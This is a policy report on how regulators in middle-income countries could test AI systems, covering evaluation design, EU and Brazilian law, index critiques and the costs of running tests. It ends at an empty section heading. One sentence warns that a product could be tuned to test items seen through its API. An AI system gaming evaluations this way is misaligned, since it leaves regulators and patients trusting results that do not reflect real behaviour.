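# AI safety testing in middle-income countries: what regulators lack and what shared evaluation suites could supply

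## What a regulator needs in order to test an AI system

To test an AI system for safety, testers run it on chosen inputs and judge the outputs to learn what the system can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. Specialists call such a test an evaluation. AI laws increasingly rely on evaluations, for example by requiring a company to show that its product is safe or by letting a regulator refuse it a licence. These laws have little effect unless somebody can run the tests, which requires test questions, software, skilled staff and permission to use the product. Several rich countries have set up public bodies to do this work, but many middle-income countries are writing AI laws without such bodies.

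The World Bank classifies economies as middle-income by their gross national income per person, converted to US dollars in a way that smooths out swings in exchange rates. It updates the groups every July. Until June 2027, lower-middle-income countries are those that had between $1,176 and $4,635 per person in 2025, and upper-middle-income countries are those that had between $4,636 and $14,375 (Our World in Data, *World Bank income groups*, 2026). India and Kenya are in the lower group, and Brazil and China are in the upper. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the two groups together had 104 economies in the previous year's list, and six economies changed group in July 2026, none of them these four. Much practical guidance on testing comes from Singapore, which is a high-income country.

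The income ceiling for middle-income countries is about twelve times the floor, and income is only a rough guide to who can test AI. Jordan moved up an income group in 2026 largely because its statisticians revised their estimate of the economy's size up by nearly 10%, which did not increase its ministries' capacity to test AI. China is the obvious exception in capacity because its companies build internationally competitive large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots). Its regulators may lack other things, but the country has the expertise.

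### From a legal duty to a set of questions

Suppose the health ministry of a lower-middle-income country licenses medical software, and a company applies to offer patients a chatbot. The chatbot answers questions about symptoms and medicines in English and the national language, and can look up a patient's appointments. Published guidance covers most of the steps the ministry would have to take.

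The ministry starts from a legal duty, such as a rule that medical software must be "safe for patients". Nobody can test for that directly, so the ministry has to turn the duty into specific risks, such as the chatbot telling a patient with chest pain to lie down and rest, inventing a dose, or showing one patient another's records. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, suggests finding the risks that apply by asking what the system can do, what its safeguards leave uncovered and how much harm each kind of failure would cause. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers ready-made test methods for five risks.

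Each risk then needs a definition precise enough to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, gives the most detailed guidance on this. It recommends that evaluators specify in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. For the chest-pain risk, the ministry might write a definition specific enough for a doctor to dispute and a tester to check: "when a patient describes any of forty listed danger signs, the reply tells the patient to seek urgent care."

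The ministry also has to decide what it is testing. The company probably built its chatbot around a language model from a large developer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product, with parts such as retrieval (which fetches documents for the model to draw on), filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to other software. A model can do well on medical exam questions while the chatbot built on it gives bad advice, perhaps because the clinic's documents are out of date. A chatbot can also perform better than its model when a filter catches the model's mistakes.

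Model risk comes from what a model is capable of, while deployment risk comes from how a particular institution uses it on particular people. Most existing work on testing concerns models, according to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a paper from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing. The foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. It stresses how much risk depends on use, since a clinical application has less room for error than a customer-service chatbot. Another organisation's test of the underlying model can therefore help a regulator, for instance by ruling out a model that works very poorly in the national language, but it is not enough to decide whether to license a particular use.

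A regulator also needs test items, the individual questions or tasks put to the system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and many are publicly available. An evaluation suite is a fuller package of items, software, scoring rules and instructions that another body can run. The pilot suggests that the ministry could use little of this material ready-made. *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that participants rarely used ready-made benchmark data except to check for offensive or harmful content in public-facing applications. Most used data made for the particular application. The ministry would likewise want questions written the way patients send them, with misspellings, two languages mixed together and the alarming symptom mentioned last. Clinicians would have to write or check the expected answers.

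Ordinary questions will not reveal every failure, so a regulator also needs red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully, for example by coaxing the chatbot into reading out a stranger's appointments. The Network's guidance covers neither red teaming nor how to build an evaluation from scratch. A ministry that followed it would know how to choose and run an existing test but would still lack the test items that matter most for its own patients.

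### Running the test and scoring the answers

To test an AI system, the ministry needs access to it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that testers reach the system as its users do, with every filter, memory feature and connected tool in place, but cut off from live services so that a test cannot cancel a real appointment. The company has to build this arrangement or at least permit it, so a ministry with no legal power to demand access gets only what the company chooses to offer.

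An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, removes part of this dependence. The ministry could test the model without asking for access, but it would need its own computers and would be testing only the model, not the rest of the product. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count computing power and model access as parts of "evaluation infrastructure", together with test data, tools, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available over time. If the ministry has only a temporary login from a company, or a grant that pays for one round of tests, it cannot repeat them later.

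A test harness sends the items to the system, records the answers and passes them on for scoring. Good harnesses are free to download, and running one can take little effort. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user enters a key for the system under test, picks a test such as "Data Disclosure", enters another key for the model that will do the scoring (GPT-4o in the example), chooses the number of prompts and presses "Run". The harness then produces a report with a grade from A to E. This would be useful to the ministry but far from enough, because a data disclosure grade doesn't measure how well the system answers questions about chest pain.

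Keeping careful records of a test takes more effort than running it. The same model can behave differently depending on which company's servers run it, and its answers vary between runs even when the tester sets its randomness to zero. The Network therefore recommends running each item several times and keeping full logs, including the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings. Without these records, a company that disputes a failed test can easily claim that the ministry tested something else.

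Scoring takes much of the skilled labour. A simple rule can check whether a reply contains the emergency number, but not whether the surrounding advice is sound. Clinicians can judge the advice, but they are slow. The usual compromise is an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against a rubric (a written description of what earns each score). Human review and automated judges were the two most popular methods in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, though many participants warned that the automated judges need controls.

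The main check on an automated judge is to compare its grades with those given by people. If the ministry runs 300 danger-sign questions five times each, it will have 1,500 replies, more than a few busy doctors will want to read. The doctors could instead grade a representative sample of 150, and the ministry could measure how often the judge agrees with them, separately for English and the national language. Separate results matter because, as Adan and colleagues note, automated judging in a 2025 international testing exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If the judge fails this check, the ministry will have to go back to paying doctors to grade the replies.

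### From a score to a licence, and back again

To turn a test score into a decision, the ministry needs a threshold below which it will refuse the licence. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concedes that no universal standard exists for systems whose uses differ so much, but it offers two ways to set a threshold. The ministry can treat some failures as unacceptable however rarely they occur, so that a single case in testing means the product must be repaired and retested. For other failures, it can compare the chatbot with something familiar, such as an earlier version or the staff who now do the job.

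A chatbot that passes a "no failures allowed" test may still fail sometimes. Suppose the chatbot handles all 300 danger-sign questions correctly. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 independent questions without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The ministry can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, provided the questions resemble what patients really ask. Running the same 300 questions five times does not provide as much evidence as running 1,500 different ones. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the ministry would need about 3,000 different questions, all handled correctly.

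If 10,000 patients a month describe a danger sign, a 1% failure rate means 100 people a month get the wrong advice. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative, which may be a telephone line that nobody answers. The judgement is partly medical and partly political, and a regulator can't get it from a test suite written abroad. The Network excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance.

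The ministry might approve the chatbot only in part, licensing it for appointments and general information while barring advice on doses. For that it needs a test report that connects results to choices, which is easier to produce if someone has considered the choices before testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with little money to start by settling what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

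Test results go out of date when the chatbot changes. The company may switch to a newer model, or the model's developer may alter the existing one without the company doing anything. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests keeping a standing set of tests to rerun after changes, with agreed triggers for doing so. This requires a legal duty on the company to report updates and a right of access for the regulator that outlasts the first licence. Retesting also requires new questions, because the company can see test items sent through its API and could tune its product to them, deliberately or not.

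### AI safety institutes and the Network

A health ministry would not normally build all of this alone. In some countries it could turn to an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the institute's job is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are by designing and running its own evaluations. The institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025. The American institute did the same later that year and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports.

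Such institutes devote much of their work to model risk. A critical-risk evaluation tests for capabilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. This work has little to do with whether a chatbot recognises a heart attack described in the national language, but the skills overlap enough that an engineer who can run one kind of test can learn to run the other.

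The institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, which is the only middle-income member. India, Brazil and China are not members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had taken its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The guidance on automated evaluation, published in July 2026, was the network's first best-practice document.

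Kenya's experience suggests that membership of the Network does not by itself give a country the ability to test AI systems. Adan and colleagues used the published records of the Network's three joint testing exercises to code what each institute did. Kenya analysed answers in Kiswahili in one exercise and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for another, which gave it real influence over content. The records do not show it running a model in any of the three. The same is true of Canada, so national income cannot be the whole explanation, and it is unclear from the records whether either country wanted a different role. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of it having its own computing power.

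"Capacity to test" is too broad a term for what a country has or lacks, because a regulator may be able to carry out some steps of testing and not others. A health ministry might have excellent clinicians and a free test harness but no right of access to the system, or it might have full legal powers but nobody to check the automated judge. A step is missing when the regulator cannot carry it out with the people, money and legal powers it has. A step can be shared when work done once, elsewhere, spares the regulator from repeating it and still gives the right answer for the people the system will serve. The questions for middle-income countries are which steps are missing and which of those can be shared.

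## Why AI laws in middle-income countries arrive without test procedures

AI laws commonly sort systems by risk. They ban a few uses, place heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as hiring or medical software, and place few requirements on the rest. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Many South American countries have followed its risk-based approach, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025).

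A country can copy the Act's risk categories and duties almost word for word, but not the standards committees, certification firms and inspectors that turn those duties into tests. A ministry that borrows the law is therefore legally required to enforce it while most of the later steps, from defining the risk to setting a threshold, are still missing.

### How the EU makes its duties testable

The Act's duties are about as vague as the health ministry's rule that software must be "safe for patients". A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and its provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act leaves the choice of metrics mostly to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard,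 but those that do get a legal presumption that their systems meet the duties it covers. The standard also gives inspectors something definite to check.

Conformity assessment is how a provider shows, before a system goes on sale, that it meets the duties. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this itself by reviewing its quality controls and technical documents and then signing a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside examiner, which the EU calls a notified body, as does AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The health chatbot would probably count as one of these devices if it advised patients on their symptoms. Many notified bodies are private firms, and a national authority must check their competence and independence before designating them.

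Once a system is on the market, each member state's surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documents, investigate the system, and order the provider to fix or withdraw it.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, including by red teaming. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from developers and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can also demand access to a model and evaluate it.

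Under this arrangement, companies do most of the testing themselves. A borrowing country therefore needs a standard for companies to test against and someone competent enough to question their reports, but it doesn't need a public laboratory that tests every high-risk system.

Even the EU is behind schedule on its AI Act. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) notes that the 27 member states had until August 2025 to meet a series of governance milestones, but only eight had formally designated their enforcement bodies. The standards writers also missed their deadline and were aiming for late 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Countries that borrowed from the Act early therefore copied duties for which the EU had not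 finished writing test methods.

Other countries will be able to use some of the European system once it is ready. A country can adopt a foreign standard and write the presumption of conformity into its own law. The standard would supply only a method, so somebody would still have to write the danger-sign questions in the national language. Outside examiners are harder to find. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners for *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI. One said that many developing countries have certification bodies for other products, but that these lack the money and staff to add AI. Anyone can read the code of practice, but the AI Office's power to demand access to a model stops at the EU's borders. A health ministry elsewhere would need its own legal power and enough commercial weight that a developer would rather comply than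 leave the market.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil has a detailed AI bill that has still not become law. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, working from a draft by a commission of jurists. *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, describes the filed version as largely inspired by European legislation. Developers would classify their own systems by risk, and high-risk systems would need robustness tests and an "algorithmic impact assessment".

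An impact assessment is a written account of what a system is for, whom it could harm and what the company has done about it. It can include test results, but a company could describe the risk of missed heart attacks at length without ever testing its chatbot on the forty danger signs. The robustness tests come closer to what a regulator needs, but "robust" needs the same work as "safe for patients" before anyone can measure it.

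Brazil's Senate passed a revised AI bill in December 2024, after receiving nearly 200 proposed amendments. The bill keeps the risk levels and attaches different rules to each, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. One of the amendments, Oliveira's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed making suppliers and developers responsible for assessing any system that a preliminary assessment rated high-risk. Who does the assessment affects what it can cover, because a developer knows the model well but the hospital or bank using it knows the people it affects. If only the developer has to assess the system, deployment risk could easily go unexamined.

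It is also undecided who would set the test method and check the results. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reports that a companion bill from the executive would create a national system for regulating and governing AI, called the SIA. Without it, the main bill would put duties on companies before the country had decided which authorities would interpret those duties.

The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received the bill in March 2025. Its special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September that year (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). On 5 November 2026 the committee was still waiting for its lead deputy's opinion, the latest status given in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026),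 an article that The Rio Times' automated newsroom produced from the Chamber's records.

Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of its provisions would take effect 730 days after publication, so if the law were published at the start of 2027, most duties would begin in early 2029. Two years is a reasonable time to write test methods if someone is assigned to write them.

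### Strategies, policies and older laws

Okolo (2024), in *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, judged that many governments in low-income and lower-middle-income countries lacked the capacity to draft and enact comprehensive AI rules. Some have since written ambitious documents anyway. In early 2026 Bangladesh published a national AI policy that would create seven regulators and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, and would require impact assessments for high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect the new data authority to open with about a dozen officials on loan from another part of government. The committee might have the power to penalise a company whose system failed a test, but someone else would have to design and run the test.

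Ghana and Indonesia are at an earlier stage. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023 and its cabinet approved it in February 2026, but the Responsible AI Office that the strategy promised did not yet exist when Chowdhury and Das wrote that April. Indonesia's strategy dates from 2020 and runs to 2045, and the ethics council it called for did not exist either. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* that Indonesia had legislative plans in March 2025 but no draft AI law open to public review. Police used facial recognition without a legal framework, so a tester would have had no legal duty to test against.

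Kenya had a testing body before it had an AI law. Its institute already belonged to the Network in February 2025, when the Tony Blair Institute described the country as still relying on data-protection and labour law while it prepared AI legislation. A draft national strategy for 2025 to 2030 called for AI-specific rules.

Regulators can enforce much existing law without AI tests. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million for taking Nigerian users' data without authorisation. Investigators can establish a violation like that from documents and data flows, but to establish that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa, they would need to run the chatbot.

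Vietnam and Kazakhstan have gone further than these countries by passing general AI laws in late 2025. Vietnam's law requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use, so the country needs assessment methods and competent assessors now, while Brazil still has time to prepare them.

### The claim of a 40-point gap

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reports that the AGILE Index found a gap of more than 40 percentage points in "regulatory implementation capacity" between high-income and middle-income countries. Chowdhury and Das repeat the figure and describe it as a gap in the ability to implement regulation.

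The index's written findings contain no such number. The index scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four "pillars". The average scores by income group were as follows.

| Pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 |
| AI governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| AI governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| AI governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

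The gap in governance instruments, the pillar closest to regulation, is 20 points. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on "effectiveness", but that pillar measures factors such as public trust in AI, the share of women among researchers and the number of open models a country has released, not whether regulators enforce rules.

One of the 17 dimensions, which the index also charts by income group, could have a gap of more than 40 points, but that gap wouldn't measure implementation. The index gives a country credit for having designated an AI governance body, introduced an impact-assessment mechanism, or developed national standards and certification. No indicator counts the systems a regulator has tested or the products it has refused. "Percentage points" is also misleading, because Zeng and colleagues rescaled most dimension scores so that the average is 50 and 25 points equal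 one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries' scores are spread. A 40-point gap would mean that the two groups were 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is large, but it wouldn't show what percentage of rules anyone carries out.

The legislation score also favours Europe. A country gets 100 points for having a comprehensive AI law in force, and EU members get them for the AI Act, even though most had not named their enforcement bodies. A country with only a draft law gets 50, as Brazil would for its stalled bill. But China, which came first in the whole index, raises the middle-income average, so the other middle-income countries must do worse on average than the table suggests.

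The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a newer survey, examines implementation more directly by collecting evidence of government action as well as policies. It covers 135 countries and finds that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and tools for enforcing them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. This supports the general complaint about unenforced rules. The 40-point figure is best left out of the argument until someone can show its source.

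### Political and legal causes

Chowdhury and Das say the gap is structural and not due to a lack of political will. Dias, who writes about developing countries more broadly, thinks a lack of will is part of the problem. Testing takes money, equipment and skilled people, and governments that face hunger or armed conflict reasonably put those problems first. But she also describes legal and political obstacles that would remain even if governments had the money.

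One reason is weak demand. Few companies in these countries build AI, so few ask for a way to prove that their products are safe. One of Dias's interviewees said that the firms that commission safety checks mostly have international clients and are responding to foreign rules such as the EU's. Weak demand is probably the most direct cause of the missing procedures, since writing a test method is tedious and the companies that need to pass the test are usually the most willing to help. Much of the existing testing therefore serves European requirements and may overlook local risks. Dias gives the example of caste discrimination in India, which a widely used bias benchmark leaves out.

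Data-protection law can also hinder testing. Dias describes the AI Center of Excellence Africa, a research organisation in Kenya that has to assess AI without moving personal data across borders. It uses federated learning, which leaves the data on local devices, together with blockchain cryptography, and both are expensive and difficult to set up. Dias says that removing names and other identifying details would protect people about as well at a fraction of the price, but the rules do not allow it. US law also stops American companies from giving foreign authorities the contents of private communications unless the two countries have a suitable agreement.

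Under these restrictions, the health ministry could still test the chatbot with questions from invented patients, without using anyone's records. It would have difficulty testing on real conversations, which are the best guide to how patients write.

Many countries also had no part in the discussions that produced international AI rules. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them. Only seven countries had joined all seven. The initiatives included the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. These initiatives produce principles and political commitments, so the figure of 118 does not show exclusion from technical standard-setting, although people sometimes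 cite it that way. International technical standards for AI come chiefly from a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Attending the Bletchley summit would not have given a health ministry a test protocol, although it might have helped the country influence which risks other governments chose to work on.

Another reason is fear of retaliation. The AI Act applies to foreign companies, and Dias reports that it provoked threats of tariffs and other trade measures. She argues that a developing country with similar rules could face similar threats and would have less power to resist them, especially if it depended on foreign aid. This is plausible, but she gives no case in which it has happened. In the closest documented example, the pressure came from industry. India's technology ministry issued an advisory requiring companies to get government approval before launching new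 AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after companies objected.

Outside help with drafting may make matters worse. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the strategy was guided by a Google paper recommending that governments turn to cloud services first. Ghana and Bangladesh worked with UNESCO and Germany's development agency, which had no such commercial interest. Chowdhury and Das consider that expertise real, but think it could not replace the institutions needed to support a borrowed framework.

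### Would regulating early hold back adoption?

Many policymakers in developing countries see AI regulation as an obstacle to using AI at all, and their best argument is that delay can do harm. *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Redondo, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which an algorithm, with human review, read half of the mammograms. The trial found 29% more cancers in that half, with no more false alarms. If a licensing rule kept such a tool out of Brazil for two years, some women would learn of their tumours later than necessary. Diniz and Redondo don't oppose regulation, but they worry that the wrong wording could turn it into a bureaucratic barrier.

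A bad rule also makes it hard for companies to plan. Jornal Empresas & Negócios argues that Brazil's bill promises predictability but could create uncertainty instead. This is most likely where a law demands robustness and nobody has said how to measure it. A large foreign developer can pay lawyers to guess what the regulator will accept, while a small local firm may drop the product.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reply that people adopt technology when they trust it and that investors prefer stable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users and helped it spread. The example supports their claim about trust more than any claim about law, because a company can secure its product without a test required by law.

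They also point to the cost of leaving systems insecure. They say that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion", but $4.12 billion is well below 1% of the continent's output, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The Tony Blair Institute argues more generally that AI businesses need some regulatory certainty, just as markets need contract law to function.

Neither side has much direct evidence from middle-income countries. Brazil has no general AI law, yet 50 million Brazilians already used generative AI, according to a household survey cited by Diniz and Redondo. People clearly didn't need regulation to create trust before they adopted it. But the same figure means that harm is a near-term prospect, and Diniz and Redondo also report 16 cases of sexual deepfakes made in Brazilian schools, with at least 72 identified victims.

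Much of the disagreement is about rules that nobody can test against. Such rules are bad for both safety and adoption because they impose costs on companies and leave the regulator unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A narrower law would reduce the problem. A rival bill in Brazil's Congress, PL 762/2026, concentrates on sectors where a mistake can kill people or deprive them of rights or essential services. Chowdhury and Das similarly recommend one well-funded regulator and a focus on two or three sectors. A country that began with medical software and lending would need far fewer test methods than one that tried to cover the whole economy. It could also ask doctors and bank supervisors, who already know what failure looks like in their fields, to help write them.

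## What testing costs and what sharing it would save

Even a regulator that limits itself to medical software has to pay for its tests. Building the test suite costs F, however many countries use it. Each country then pays A to adapt the suite to its own languages, medicines and laws, and R to run it on a product. Countries that share a suite also pay S for coordination, which includes meetings, a secretariat and the long process of agreeing on what to test.

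Sharing saves money mainly because the countries split one payment of F instead of each paying it in full. The size of the saving depends on how F compares with the other costs. There are many published figures for R, few for F and almost none for A and S.

### What governments have set aside

Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, against $65 million for the UK's AI safety institute, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. The comparison is rough because the figures for the three institutes come from a 2024 paper, and Canada's is probably a total for several years. It matches the C$50 million that the 2024 federal budget set aside for the whole institute, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* The British figure is now too low, since Britain's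 technology department, DSIT, planned £66 million (more than $80 million) for its institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, has more than 100 technical staff. A health ministry could not afford that many, but it does not need to study the most advanced models in such depth. To license a chatbot, it needs a few capable people and a suitable test, and the computing may be the cheapest part.

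### What it costs to run a test

In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, a benchmark, and used it to test 30 language models on 42 scenarios. Dias reports that the testing cost $38,001 in API fees for the closed models and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, for the open ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates the total cost at roughly $100,000, or a little over $3,000 per model.

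HELM mostly asked models single questions. Many newer benchmarks test agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, each requiring at least one more call to the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used that leaderboard's records to calculate the cost of running one agent through one benchmark.

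| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Repairs software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The median costs of the seven benchmarks Ndzomga priced add up to about $800. The airline test is the closest to what the health chatbot does, because changing a flight is much like changing an appointment. It costs $22, which almost any ministry could afford.

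Harder tests and newer models cost more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports June 2026 costs of $64 to $2,270 for a single pass, based on three frontier models and five agent benchmarks. The Hugging Face article estimates that one pass of PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 including grading.

Running a test only once also gives weak evidence. The same article cites a benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Repeating every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

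API providers charge by the token, which is a whole word or part of one. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, against $0.30 and $1.20 for MiniMax M2.7. A ministry has to test the model that the company's chatbot uses, even if it is the expensive one, but it can save money by choosing a cheaper automated judge. It should also treat published costs as rough guides, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that leaderboard costs differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

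Researchers have found ways to make testing cheaper, but not all of them suit a regulator. In most of the benchmarks Ndzomga studied, keeping only the tasks of medium difficulty cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. Predictions of their actual scores were much less reliable when the agents were of a new type. This is a problem for a ministry with a pass mark, which needs the scores, though a ranking may be enough for a hospital choosing between two chatbots. Shi and colleagues instead stop each run once its outcome looks clear, which saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by one or two percentage points on average. Their method learns from earlier runs of the same benchmark, which a new suite in a national language wouldn't have.

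*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly, so the cost of running tests on ordinary products should fall. Tests for dangerous capabilities are different. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, explains that an agent's score depends on how much the tester lets it spend, so some testers set the limit high enough for the success rate to level off. A regulator that ran out of money before that point could wrongly conclude that a model lacked a capability it would have shown with a larger budget.

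More money would not solve every problem. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers of unreleased models often share a single connection with a usage cap, and some get only days to test.

### Renting the chips

A ministry that tests an open-weight model itself needs GPUs. Dias cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's GPU cluster capacity and China has 15%, and that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, describes a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform. Only 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 4% paid for them in the cloud, where most could afford no more than $1,000 a month.

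For testing, this shortage matters less than it seems, because a tester can rent a chip remotely for a few hours. Dias gives Google cloud prices of $500 to $64,000 a month, but few tests need a machine for a whole month. The Hugging Face article assumes a rate of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 400 hours. Location becomes an obstacle when a test uses patients' records that the law forbids sending abroad.

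### Why some languages cost more

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers build tokenizers from large collections of text in which English is usually the most common language, so a common English word is often a single token while a word in Tamil may be several. The same test therefore uses more tokens in Tamil than in English and costs more to run. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) documented the resulting differences in API fees, extending an earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages.

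Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about programming errors from English into five languages and counted the tokens with three tokenizers. The ratios of translated to English token counts were as follows.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
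| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Yoruba has the highest ratio with GPT-4o's tokenizer even though it uses Latin letters, so the alphabet can't be the whole explanation. Roy and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer's vocabulary may represent Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters poorly. Qwen and Mistral are open-weight models, so a ministry that chose one to save on API fees could need more computing power for each question.

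These ratios are only a first estimate for a medical test, because the texts were about programming and speakers fully checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations. The translations also kept English error names, which probably made the ratios too low.

The extra tokens needed for Yoruba would add little to the ministry's bill. Suppose it runs 300 danger-sign questions five times each, and that in English each question with its instructions takes 500 tokens and each reply 300. At GPT-5.5's prices, the 1,500 exchanges would cost about $17 in English. If that model split Yoruba into tokens as GPT-4o does, they would cost about $41 in Yoruba. The same ratio would raise HELM's API fees from $38,001 to about $90,000, so the premium matters much more in very large tests.

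*The Token Tax* (2025) gives a steeper estimate for training a model, where twice as many tokens require four times the computation. API fees rise only in proportion to the number of tokens.

Yoruba's higher token count also affects the product itself. Roy and colleagues estimate that a model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once can fit only as much content in Yoruba as it could in about 54,000 tokens of English. A Yoruba chatbot could therefore consult fewer of the clinic's documents before answering.

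### What it costs to build, adapt and coordinate

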